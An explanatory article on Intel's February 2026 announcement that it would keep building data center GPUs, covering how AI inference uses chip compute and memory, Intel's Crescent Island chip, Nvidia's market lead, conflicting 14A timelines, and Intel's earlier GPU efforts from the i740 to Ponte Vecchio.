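# Intel's February 2026 GPU Announcement and the Chips Behind It

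## What does a GPU do in an AI data center?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but companies that run AI models now buy millions of them, mostly from Nvidia. Intel became known for the other main kind of processor, the central processing unit, or CPU. In February 2026, its chief executive said Intel would build GPUs, although it had already been building them for years. The performance of its newest GPU depends largely on how AI models use a chip's computing power and memory.

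A CPU runs the operating system and nearly everything else on a computer. Most of that work consists of long chains of steps, each depending on the one before, so designers give much of a CPU's area to circuits that speed up a single chain, such as large caches (fast memory on the chip) and logic that predicts the next instruction. In a GPU, most of that area goes to arithmetic units. They work in groups, and every unit in a group carries out the same instruction on a different piece of data. This works well for graphics, because the color of one pixel rarely depends on the color of the next, but poorly for programs with many decisions, because the units in a group cannot easily carry out different instructions at the same time.

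AMD, which makes both CPUs and GPUs, has launched a reference design (a plan for server manufacturers to build from) for a rack of up to 144 server CPUs. A full rack runs nearly 74,000 threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). That is about 500 per CPU. One large Nvidia GPU has more than 100,000 threads in progress at once, but they are much simpler, and the two counts are not really comparable.

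A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables called matrices. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Multiplying a list by a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes about 67 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. The 8,192 results don't depend on one another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them all at the same time. Since 2017, Nvidia's data center GPUs have also had units called tensor cores, which multiply an entire small block of a matrix in one operation.

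A GPU is an accelerator, a chip that speeds up one kind of work for a CPU. A server full of GPUs still needs CPUs to feed them data and to run the ordinary programs that AI agents call on. Kovar reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said cloud providers added a significant number of the company's server CPUs for agents in the third quarter of 2026.

### Training and inference

Training sets the model's weights. The software runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how far off its predictions of each next token were, makes a small correction to every weight, and repeats the process with more text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The estimate uses a rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each training token,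 with 15 trillion tokens. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause would need about 200 years, so developers spread training over thousands of GPUs connected by fast links.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion for this model. By that count, the same chip could generate 7,000 tokens a second. It would generate far fewer for a single user, because it first has to read the weights from memory.

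### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and must finish each token before starting the next.

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second, reads 4,000 GB a second from memory, and has enough memory to hold all of Llama 3 70B, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. To decode one token for one user, the chip has to read all 140 GB, which takes 35 milliseconds, while the calculations take only 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the chip can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. Doubling its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, would nearly double that rate, while doubling its arithmetic speed would barely change it.

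When the chip processes a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it still needs to read the weights only about once, but it uses each of them 4,000 times. The calculations therefore take 560 milliseconds and the reading takes 35, so arithmetic speed is the bottleneck rather than memory speed.

Engineers express this with a formula called the roofline model. If P is a chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations a task performs per byte read, then the chip's maximum speed on that task is the smaller of P and B × I. The two are equal when I = P/B, which is 250 operations per byte for the imaginary chip. Decode for one user at 16 bits performs about one operation per byte. Prefill performs roughly one per byte for each token in the prompt, so in theory a prompt of a few hundred tokens should be enough to make arithmetic the limit. Real chips need longer prompts,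 and *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) puts the changeover at about 1,000 tokens.

The same paper reports prefill tests of four Qwen3 models on one Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. About 97% of the memory bandwidth went unused with prompts of 4,000 tokens, and more than 99% with prompts of 16,000 tokens. Someone who buys such a GPU for prefill alone therefore pays for a lot of bandwidth they don't use.

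Operators can partly reduce decode's dependence on memory by serving many users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for the next token of every user in the batch. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists batching among the software methods that make decode less dependent on memory. It also notes that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, which leaves room for a chip that is good at only one of them. Ma and Patterson, both Google engineers, wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no GPU or TPU (Google's own accelerator) designed solely for language model inference. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by October Google had one TPU for training and another, the 8i, for inference.

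### What the memory has to hold

Batching has a limit, and the limit comes from the KV cache. To choose the next token, a model compares the current position in the text with every earlier one, and for this it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each of its layers. Calculating them afresh at every step would be a great waste, so the software keeps them in memory. At 16 bits, the size in bytes for one user is

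2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value and the last for the two bytes in each number. (A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel.) Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, which comes to about a third of a megabyte per token. Patel and Singh give 1.3 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. The chip must read the cache again for every new token, so at the longer length the imaginary chip slows from 29 tokens a second to 22.

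Each user also has a separate cache. Thirty-two users with texts of 128,000 tokens each would need nearly 1,400 GB for their caches alone, ten times the space the weights take up. Users in a batch can't share the work of reading these caches, so Patel and Singh describe this part of decode as limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

Model designers have shrunk the cache considerably. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has separate keys and values for every head. At 128,000 tokens, far more than it could accept, its cache would take 618 GB, compared with 350 GB for its weights. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses keys and values together, which cuts the cache to roughly a tenth of what GPT-3's scheme would need.

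A second way to save memory is to use fewer bits per number. The 70 billion weights that fill 140 GB at 16 bits fill 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4. Since decode speed depends on the bytes read, the imaginary chip's ceiling for short texts rises from 29 tokens a second to 57 at 8 bits and 114 at 4. The small formats are usually called FP8 and FP4, where FP stands for floating point, a way of writing numbers that covers both very large and very small ones. Fewer bits mean less precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software stores an extra scaling factor for each small group of weights. GPTQ, one of the methods that Patel and Singh review, reduces weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate results that flow through the model are harder to store in fewer bits, because in larger models a few of them are around a hundred times bigger than the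 rest. Small formats also speed up prefill if the chip has circuits for them, which typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many small blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one large block, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. At 16 bits per weight, it fills 93 GB of memory, but decoding a token for one user requires reading only about 26 GB. The memory must still hold every expert because the next token may go to different ones. These models therefore need little computation for their size but a lot of memory. Ma and Patterson count them as a burden on inference hardware for that reason, and because more data must move between chips when one chip cannot hold every expert.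 With a large batch, some of the saving in reading also disappears, since the users' tokens together use most of the experts.

### HBM and LPDDR5X

Buyers therefore care about how much a GPU's memory holds and how fast the chip can read it. The most powerful AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of up to 16 memory dies right beside the processor. In HBM4, the 2026 version, each stack has 2,048 data connections. LPDDR5X belongs to a family of low-power memory that manufacturers developed for phones and laptops. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for HBM4 and for LPDDR5, the slightly slower predecessor of LPDDR5X.

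| | One HBM4 stack | One LPDDR5 module |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 16 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| Power | 40 W | 3 W |

Three LPDDR5 modules hold as much data as one HBM4 stack and draw less than a quarter of the power, but they deliver less than a tenth of the bandwidth. Matching the stack's bandwidth would take 32 modules, drawing 96 watts in total. LPDDR5 therefore provides more capacity per watt than HBM4 but less bandwidth per watt.

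HBM's price is another disadvantage. Ma and Patterson's figures show that it rose 35% per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 server memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. (They give no comparable figures for LPDDR.) Prices of every kind of memory surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening in the long run. HBM is also scarce. The International Energy Agency, cited by Patel and Singh, expects the shortage that began in 2025 to last until at least the end of 2027.

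Intel chose LPDDR5X memory for its new data center GPU, code-named Crescent Island. The company's slides, Mohan and Jiang's *Crescent Island* (2026), list up to 480 GB of it and describe the chip as "prefill optimized".

### Who sells the chips

Nvidia dominates the market. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, including networking equipment as well as GPUs. That was up 110% from a year earlier and made up most of its $115.8 billion total revenue. AMD, its nearest rival in GPUs, had data center revenue of $8.5 billion in the third quarter, including server CPUs. That was about a thirteenth of Nvidia's figure, but it was up 97% and a record for AMD. Kovar reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have all started up racks of AMD's latest AI GPU, the MI455X. Nvidia's advantage also rests on software, above all CUDA,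 which most AI programmers use to write code for its GPUs.

The larger challenge so far has come from Nvidia's own customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips for their data centers, though Google and Amazon do so in far greater numbers, according to the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that Google had more AI computing power than any of the other three at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. Google has also begun to place TPU systems in customers' own data centers, and counts more than 100 significant TPU customers. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip business as a whole passed an annual run rate of $25 billion by the middle of 2026. Amazon also plans to offer its Trainium accelerators to customers outside its own operations.

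Revenue is an awkward measure for chips that a company makes for its own use. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* instead counts computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. For the last quarter of 2025, it credits Nvidia with 2.96 million units, or 65.5% of the total, and Google with 976,000. AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei each have between 132,000 and 226,000. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is a fair guide to performance in training and prefill but not in decode, where it is a poor guide.

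Intel is not among those five. It mainly sells CPUs for PCs and servers, and its server CPUs are called Xeon. Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay other companies, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them, while Intel designs and manufactures its own. Its manufacturing arm, Intel Foundry, also seeks orders from outside customers. Its newest manufacturing process is called 18A, and 14A is next. Over the past decade, Intel lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC and missed most of the spending on AI chips, despite several attempts at GPUs and other accelerators. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, had spent decades investing in chip start-ups and had run Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software.

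## What did Lip-Bu Tan announce in February 2026?

On February 3, 2026, Tan committed Intel to building GPUs in a brief answer during an interview at the AI Summit in San Francisco, hosted by the networking equipment maker Cisco. The interviewer was Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer. The summit consisted of conversations with the heads of AI and chip companies. It had "no product announcements", according to theCUBE Research's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), and Tan did not announce a specific product.

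Tan spent most of his session, Cisco's *Silicon & AI*, on factories and shortages. He said that 18A's yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work) had been weak when he took over and was now improving by 7–8% a month, according to Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit* (2026). He called memory the biggest challenge for many of his customers and said suppliers had told him to expect no relief until 2028, according to CRN's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026). He also said that nearly every chief executive he dealt with was calling to ask for more chips than Intel could make. None of the three takeaways in Cisco's own recap of the session mentions GPUs.

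### The question and the answer

Tan had been talking for some time about Intel's manufacturing when Patel asked, "does Intel build GPUs in the future?" Tan replied, "Yes. And I just hired the Chief GPU architect." He added that the architect was very good and had taken some persuading. HotHardware's *Intel Commits To Future GPU Releases With Latest Hire* quotes the rest of the answer from a transcript, in which Tan said he had told the architect that "not just CPU, GPU is also very important", since different workloads need different chips. Tan also said he was not "hung up with just Xeon" and would embrace RISC-V as well. RISC-V is an open alternative to x86, the instruction set (the basic commands a processor carries out) that Intel's CPUs use.

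Patel then said, in summary, that Intel would build CPUs and GPUs, make both in its own foundry, open that foundry to other companies, and work with other GPU makers. Tan replied, "That's right."

Intel already had such a partner in Nvidia, which had completed a $5 billion investment in Intel in the last quarter of 2025. Intel was also developing a custom Xeon that connects to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. Constellation Insights' *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption* (2026) describes the plan as both partnering and competing with GPU vendors.

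HotHardware took Tan's "That's right" as a commitment to make Intel's GPUs in Intel's own factories and wrote that this would be a first. TSMC makes the GPUs for Intel's recent Arc graphics cards, so in-house production would be a change from those, but Intel has long made the graphics units inside many of its PC processors. Tan was also agreeing to someone else's four-part summary. He may well intend to make the GPUs in-house, but his reply doesn't rule out buying some of the silicon from TSMC.

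In his answer, Tan did not name a product, give a date or price, or say which manufacturing process Intel would use. He also did not mention Crescent Island, which Intel had announced the previous October.

### What Tan told Reuters

Tan gave a few more details that day in an interview on the sidelines of the summit. The Reuters article *Intel CEO says company will make GPUs, popularized by Nvidia* (Dastin and Nellis) reported that the effort would target data centers and that the new architect would report to Kevork Kechichian, who heads Intel's data center business. "We're working with customers, and will then define what the customer needs," Tan said.

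Tan was presumably talking about the GPUs that come after Crescent Island. If Intel still had to define what customers needed, it had not settled the design, but it had announced Crescent Island's memory type and intended use months earlier.

Kechichian had also joined Intel recently, in September 2025. He came from the chip designer Arm, where he had been head of engineering, and had earlier worked at NXP and Qualcomm. Intel put him in charge of its data center group, including Xeon (Intel, 2025). AI chips were then in a separate group under Sachin Katti, who left for OpenAI in November. Tan at first said he would run that group himself, but by late January he had combined it with the data center business under Kechichian. As of February, Kechichian was responsible for both Intel's server CPUs and its data center GPUs. Tan said he did this because the two product lines "must advance together".

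### Eric Demers

Tan didn't name the architect on stage, but the hiring of Eric Demers (spelled "Demmers" by Reuters) had been public for more than two weeks. The trade publication CRN broke the news on January 16, the date given in Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) hires Qualcomm (QCOM) executive to lead GPU engineering* (2026). In CRN's *Intel Hires Qualcomm Executive To Lead GPU Engineering For Data Centers*, Demers said he would start the following week as a senior vice president, leading GPU engineering with a focus on AI.

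Demers worked at several smaller chip firms, including Silicon Graphics, before he joined the graphics company ATI in 2000. He was one of the engineers behind the Radeon 9700 Pro, which HotHardware calls the first ATI card to put Nvidia seriously on the defensive. PC Gamer's *Intel CEO commits to building new GPUs* credits him with designing that card's chip, the R300, and the later R600. AMD bought ATI in 2006, and Demers became chief technology officer of its graphics division.

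In 2012 Demers moved to Qualcomm, which had bought ATI's mobile graphics business three years earlier. He spent nearly 14 years there and led the development of its Adreno GPUs. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, told CRN that Demers's move to Intel was "bigger than people realize", because he is one of the few people who can design a GPU architecture from the ground up.

Sag also thought the new job was a natural fit for Demers, since much of Qualcomm's recent GPU work had focused on running AI efficiently. Sag is probably right about the arithmetic units, but Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs go into phones, PCs, cars and headsets. A phone's GPU works alone on a few watts, while a data center GPU may draw hundreds of watts and run one model jointly with many other GPUs. Demers has a strong record in GPU design, but CRN's account of his career includes no data center product.

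PC Gamer doesn't expect an Intel GPU developed fully under Demers until around the end of the decade. Designing a large chip takes years, and Intel had announced Crescent Island three months before he arrived.

### Starting or continuing?

Much of the press reported the answer as Intel's entry into a new business. Szkutak (2026), in *Intel will start making GPUs, a market dominated by Nvidia*, wrote for TechCrunch that the company would "start producing a new type of chip". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Intel to Build GPUs as It Pushes Deeper Into AI Hardware* attributed the sentence "Intel will start producing GPUs" to Tan. That sentence is not in the exchange as HotHardware and PC Gamer quote it, and it is almost identical to Szkutak's paraphrase, so it is most likely a reporter's words misattributed to Tan.

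PC hardware publications took the same answer as a promise to stay in the graphics business. They had spent years reporting rumors that Intel would close that business, and the day before, PC Gamer had covered claims that Intel had dropped its next gaming card, the Arc B770. PC Gamer called the answer Tan's first clear commitment to GPUs since he became chief executive. Zuhair agreed in *Intel Shows No Signs of Leaving the GPU Business*, an article for Wccftech, but he ran two of Tan's answers together. He quoted "That's right", Tan's reply to Patel's summary, and then the sentence about hiring an architect, which Tan had said in answer to the earlier question. That order makes the hire sound like part of a plan to make GPUs in Intel's own factories.

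Patel asked only about the future, so a plain "yes" could mean that Intel would start making GPUs or that it would keep making them. The word "start" came from the reporters. Intel was already selling GPUs, and in January CRN had described Intel's strategy as one new GPU a year, beginning with Crescent Island. Tan was committing Intel to keep making GPUs, and the headlines that called them a new type of chip for Intel were wrong.

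Intel had made GPUs for years, but it was starting a new design effort. The GPUs that Tan described to Reuters did not yet have a specification, and their chief architect had been at Intel for about two weeks.

HotHardware and PC Gamer both noted that the conversation was about AI and servers, and Tan confirmed to Reuters that Intel was targeting data centers. HotHardware pointed out that Nvidia bases its gaming GPUs on the same designs as its AI chips. Intel could do the same, but Tan made no promises about gaming GPUs.

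### The strategy in January

Twelve days before the summit, Tan had been much vaguer. *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026) contains the remarks that he and David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, prepared for investors on the results for the last quarter of 2025. Tan said that Intel had been developing a broader AI and accelerator strategy over several quarters and planned to "refine" it "in the coming months". The strategy would include ways to combine x86 CPUs with both programmable accelerator circuits, which can run many different programs, and fixed-function ones, which do a single job. GPUs are programmable, but so are many other AI chips. The intended uses were reasoning models, AI agents, robots and other "physical AI", and large-scale inference.

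In his remarks, Tan mentioned seven generations of Intel CPUs by code name. He mentioned GPUs only in passing and did not mention Crescent Island. He said more about custom chips, which Intel designs for individual customers. Intel's revenue from custom chips had passed an annual rate of $1 billion, and he promised the business "significantly more focus, resources and investment dollars".

Tan's answer to Patel was more definite than anything he had told investors in January. It confirmed that GPUs would stay in the plan, and the Reuters interview added the target market and the chain of command. But the strategy he had promised to refine was still incomplete, because he had not explained how Intel would divide its money among GPUs, custom chips and other accelerators, or which it would sell for each kind of AI work.

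The January remarks also suggested that Intel had no factory capacity to spare. Tan said he was disappointed that Intel could not meet demand for its existing products, and Zinsner said data center revenue would have been "meaningfully higher" with more supply. A new GPU made in-house would have to compete for capacity with Xeon CPUs that customers were already waiting for, at least until Intel added more capacity.

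### When will 14A be ready?

Reports of the summit also differed by about three years on the timing of 14A, the manufacturing process that follows 18A. Intel expects 14A to deliver 15–20% more performance than 18A at the same power, or the same performance at 25–35% less power. Tan did not link the GPUs to 14A, but a GPU that Intel began to design in 2026 could plausibly use it.

When Intel introduces a new manufacturing process, it first gives chip designers a process design kit (PDK) with the rules and models they need to lay out a chip. Risk production comes later, when the factory makes early batches before it has fully proved the process, so some of the chips may be unusable. Volume production usually follows about a year later.

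Dastin and Nellis reported Tan as saying that volume manufacturing on 14A would likely ramp up later in 2026. On stage that day, however, he had put risk production in 2028 and volume production in 2029. Converge Digest and Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Cisco AI Summit 2026 summary* (2026) both give those dates, and a member of the SemiWiki forum, user nl (2026), in *Intel 14A risk production in 2028, HVM in 2029*, places them 51 minutes and 40 seconds into the recording. ("HVM" is high-volume manufacturing.)

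The Reuters date can't be right. Tan told investors in January that outside customers would begin choosing suppliers for 14A in the second half of 2026 and continue into the first half of 2027. Intel could hardly be making their chips in volume before they had placed orders. According to Quartr's summary, customers would commit to *volumes* in the second half of 2026. Tan also told Reuters that customers must say which product they want made, and how many, before Intel can build the capacity. He was probably talking about orders, and the reporters understood him to mean production.

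The dates Tan gave on stage were later than Intel's earlier date of 2027 for risk production. SemiAnalysis' *Did Intel just delay their 14A node by a year?* suggested that either 14A had slipped by a year or Tan was giving a cautious timetable for outside customers only. A participant in the SemiWiki discussion guessed that 2027 was for Intel's own chips and 2028 for everyone else's. Tan repeated the later dates at a J.P. Morgan conference in May, as TechSpot (2026) reported, but did not explain the difference.

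Intel released its next figures on July 23. In the second-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said that risk production "for our internal products" remained on track for the second half of 2027. They added that Intel had decided during the quarter to commit fully to high-volume ramps in 2028.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Risk production | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
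| February 3 | Tan on stage | 2028 | 2029 |
| February 3 | Tan's interview, as Dastin and Nellis reported it | Not given | Later in 2026 |
| May | J.P. Morgan conference | 2028 | 2029 |
| July 23 | Intel's earnings call | Second half of 2027, for Intel's own products | 2028 |

The July wording supports the idea of two timetables. Tan and Zinsner said the 2027 date "remained" on track, which suggests Intel had never dropped that date for its own chips. However, Intel may really have moved volume production up to 2028, since they described this as a new decision and said Intel had increased spending on 14A to prepare.

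Intel has kept to the schedule since then, releasing version 0.9 of the design kit in October. *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) reports that Intel has checked the rules and models in that version against test chips, so customers can begin serious design work. At a UBS conference in early December, Zinsner said that version 1.0 would follow soon, and John Pitzer, who runs investor relations, again gave 2027 as the date for risk production of Intel's own products. *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (快科技, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that Tesla has confirmed it will use 14A for its Terafab chip factory project, making Tesla the first major outside customer.

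## Had Intel made GPUs before?

Intel sold its first graphics chip in 1982, and since about 2010 it has built a GPU into most of its PC processors. It has had far less success with AI accelerators and with discrete GPUs, which are separate chips, usually on their own card with their own memory. Intel canceled several of these products before they went on sale and dropped others after a generation or two.

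### The i740

Intel's first 3D chip for PC graphics cards, the i740, went on sale in February 1998. *Famous Graphics chips* (Peddie, 2019) traces the chip's technology to Real3D, a division of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin that had made graphics hardware for flight simulators and Sega's arcade machines. Intel bought a 20% stake in Real3D.

Intel also wanted the chip to promote AGP, a new connector between the graphics card and the rest of the PC. To draw a 3D scene, a graphics chip covers each surface with an image called a texture, and most cards kept their textures in their own memory. The i740 fetched them from the PC's main memory over AGP instead, so card makers could use less memory. But AGP could carry at most 533 MB a second, while the card's own memory could deliver 800 MB a second, based on its published width and clock speed. The i740 also had to share main memory with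 the CPU, so it was short of bandwidth. Peddie writes that texturing from main memory never caught on.

Almost a hundred companies signed up to make i740 cards within a year, and Intel shipped about four million chips, roughly 4% of the market. Chips from Nvidia, ATI and others were faster, so Intel had to compete on price. It listed the chip at $28 in volume, but dealers in Taiwan sold it for $7 to $18. The card also worked badly with motherboards that used other companies' chipsets, according to Raspberry Pi's *Remembering Intel 740*, and the Intel-based PCs that suited it were expensive. Intel ended the project in 1999.

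Intel kept making graphics for cheaper PCs, first inside the chipset on the motherboard and later in the same package as the CPU. These integrated GPUs share the PC's main memory and run on a few watts, which is enough for office work, video and simple games. Because nearly every Intel PC has one, Intel became the largest supplier of PC graphics by number of units. Its later data center GPUs also grew out of this work. Ponte Vecchio, the largest of them, scaled up the structure of the integrated GPUs, according to *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Intel, Argonne National Laboratory and the computer maker HPE.

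### Larrabee and Xeon Phi

In 2005 Intel started a project called Larrabee, because GPUs were taking a growing share of what PC makers spent on chips. IEEE Computer Society's *Intel's fourth graphics attempt* describes the planned chip as having dozens of small x86 cores, based on the Pentium of the 1990s. Each core had a vector unit that could process sixteen 32-bit numbers at once. Paul Otellini, then chief executive, said in 2007 that Larrabee would arrive in 2010 and compete with AMD and Nvidia in high-end graphics.

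An ordinary GPU has fixed circuits for the standard steps of drawing, such as rasterization, which works out which pixels a triangle covers. Larrabee had fixed circuits for textures and video output but did nearly everything else in software. Game developers could have changed any of the steps done in software, and programmers could have used familiar x86 tools. But a general-purpose core needs more instructions and more energy to do what a small fixed circuit does directly.

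In November 2009, Intel showed an overclocked Larrabee card multiplying matrices at just over a trillion operations a second. AMD's best single-GPU card at the time had a theoretical peak of 2.7 trillion, although a measured speed and a theoretical peak aren't directly comparable. Less than three weeks later, Intel said the chip and its software were behind schedule and that it would not sell the first version as a graphics card. In a May 2010 blog post, it ruled out any discrete graphics product (Smith, *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU, Will Not Bring a Discrete Graphics Product*, 2010). Intel would concentrate on integrated graphics and on processors for supercomputers, according to Engadget's *Intel kills Larrabee discrete GPU, will focus on integrated graphics* (2010).

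Tom Piazza, who ran graphics architecture at Intel, gave the plainest explanation that September. PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larabee was 'impractical' and power hungry* (2010) quotes him as saying it was "impractical to try to do all the functions in software". He also said that the approach had run into trouble with performance per watt, and that a rasterizer takes up so little space on a chip that there is no reason to make it programmable. Outside observers had other suspicions. Perils of Parallel (2010), a blog on parallel computing, blamed memory bandwidth and probably the cost of software, while AnandTech could not rule out manufacturing, performance or driver problems. (A driver is the software that lets an operating system and its programs use a GPU.)

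Tom Forsyth, one of Larrabee's architects, defended the project in 2016, writing that the card ran hundreds of DirectX games, according to PC Perspective's *Intel Larrabee post mortem by Tom Forsyth* (2016). The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy* quotes another defense from inside the team, that Larrabee was "never primarily a graphics card". On this account, Intel's existing graphics team could have built a good conventional GPU, but management didn't want one. That may well describe the engineers' goal, but Otellini had told the public something different.

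Pat Gelsinger, who had backed Larrabee before he left Intel in September 2009, said in a 2019 interview that Nvidia would be a quarter of its size if Intel had stayed with the project. Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the server company Oxide, replied that Larrabee was an "unusable disaster", that Nvidia already had a clear lead in 2009 and that Intel has always struggled with software. Cantrill's argument is stronger, because Intel did stay with the architecture for most of another decade, though only for supercomputers.

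Intel sold the descendants of Larrabee as Xeon Phi. IEEE Computer Society quotes Forsyth as saying that the first supercomputing version was the same chip on nearly the same board, without the connector for a monitor. The first Xeon Phi products came out in November 2012. They had up to 61 cores and could do about a trillion 64-bit operations a second. Researchers could move existing x86 programs to them with fewer changes than a GPU required, though making those programs fast still took careful work to fill the vector units. China's Tianhe-2, which used Xeon Phi cards alongside ordinary Xeons, led the TOP500 list of supercomputers from June 2013 to November 2015.

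A 2016 version had up to 72 cores and could run an operating system without a separate CPU, and a later one had extra circuits for deep learning. By then, most AI researchers were using Nvidia's GPUs. Intel canceled the next model, Knights Hill, in 2017 amid long delays to its 10-nanometer manufacturing process, and then phased out the whole line. Intel kept the vector instructions, which moved into mainstream CPUs as AVX-512. Forsyth describes that history in a talk listed on his page *Larrabee information*.

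### Arc graphics cards

Intel tried again after it hired Raja Koduri, AMD's graphics chief, in November 2017. It planned a single family of designs, Xe, for everything from laptops to supercomputers. It promised a discrete GPU by 2020 and released a small laptop chip that year. Its first serious gaming GPUs, sold under the Arc name, came out in laptops in March 2022. The main desktop cards, the A750 and A770, followed that October.

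Intel priced the two desktop cards at $289 and up to $349 to undercut Nvidia in the middle of the market. The A770 performed roughly like Nvidia's RTX 3060, but its chip was almost 50% larger. The drivers were a bigger problem for buyers. Nvidia and AMD had been tuning theirs for individual games for decades, while many older games ran poorly on Arc at first. Intel fixed much of this in the following months. The cards had also missed the 2021 shortage, when almost any graphics card would have sold.

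The second generation, Battlemage, arrived at the end of 2024. Its first card, the B580, had 12 GB of memory for $249 and got much better reviews than the first generation. As Zuhair notes, professional versions followed in the second half of 2025. The Arc Pro B50 has 16 GB and the B60 has 24 GB, and in 2026 Intel added the B70 with 32 GB. Intel promotes these cards for running AI models on workstations and small servers. Llama 3 70B at 4 bits per weight is slightly too big for one B70, but two could hold it with room for a KV cache.

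### Arctic Sound and Ponte Vecchio

Intel planned two much larger Xe GPUs for data centers, Arctic Sound and Ponte Vecchio. Arctic Sound was to combine one, two or four identical tiles (small dies that work together as one chip), so Intel could cover several levels of performance with one design. *Intel's Cancelled Arctic Sound 'Xe-HP' GPU Resurfaces With Dual Tiles & Quad-HBM2E* (Mujtaba, 2026) estimates 12 trillion 32-bit operations a second for one tile and 36 trillion for four. Four tiles would have been only three times as fast because they would have needed a lower clock speed to limit power. Intel canceled the chip in 2021. A buyer who ordered a Ponte Vecchio in 2026 received a two-tile Arctic Sound sample instead, with 32 GB of HBM according to the headline of *Intel's long-lost data center prototype 'Arctic Sound' Xe-HP multi-tile GPU surfaces* (Nasir, 2026). Intel reused the code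 name for a more modest server card based on Arc, which it sold from 2022 as the Flex Series, mainly for streaming video and games.

Ponte Vecchio did reach customers. Intel launched it in January 2023 as the Data Center GPU Max Series. Intel was already selling the Flex Series by then and had offered a small server GPU for cloud gaming since 2020, although *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) calls Ponte Vecchio Intel's first discrete GPU focused on data centers. Ponte Vecchio was much larger than those earlier GPUs, with over 100 billion transistors spread over dozens of tiles and 128 GB of HBM.

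Intel made Ponte Vecchio mainly for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne in Illinois. In 2015, the US Department of Energy and Intel planned a 180-petaflop machine based on Xeon Phi for 2018. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.) After the trouble with Knights Hill, they replaced that plan in 2017 with one for a full exaflop in 2021. In 2020 Intel disclosed that its 7-nanometer process, which it had meant to use for Ponte Vecchio's compute tiles, was a year behind schedule, and it moved those tiles to TSMC. Technicians installed the last of Aurora's 10,624 nodes in June 2023, and Argonne opened the machine to general users in early 2025, according to Allen and colleagues. By then Frontier, a supercomputer that uses AMD's MI250X GPUs, had already become the first in the United States to pass an exaflop.

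Each node has two Xeon CPUs and six Ponte Vecchios. TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.585 exaflops on 5,439 nodes in an early run and 1.012 exaflops on 9,234 nodes later. Nearly all of the gain came from using more nodes, since speed per node rose by only about 2%. The second result made Aurora the second-fastest system on the list in 2024. In November 2026 it ranked fourth (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

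Aurora reached 11.64 exaflops, then the best result in the world, in a version of the test that does most of the arithmetic at lower precision, as AI software does.

### How fast was Ponte Vecchio?

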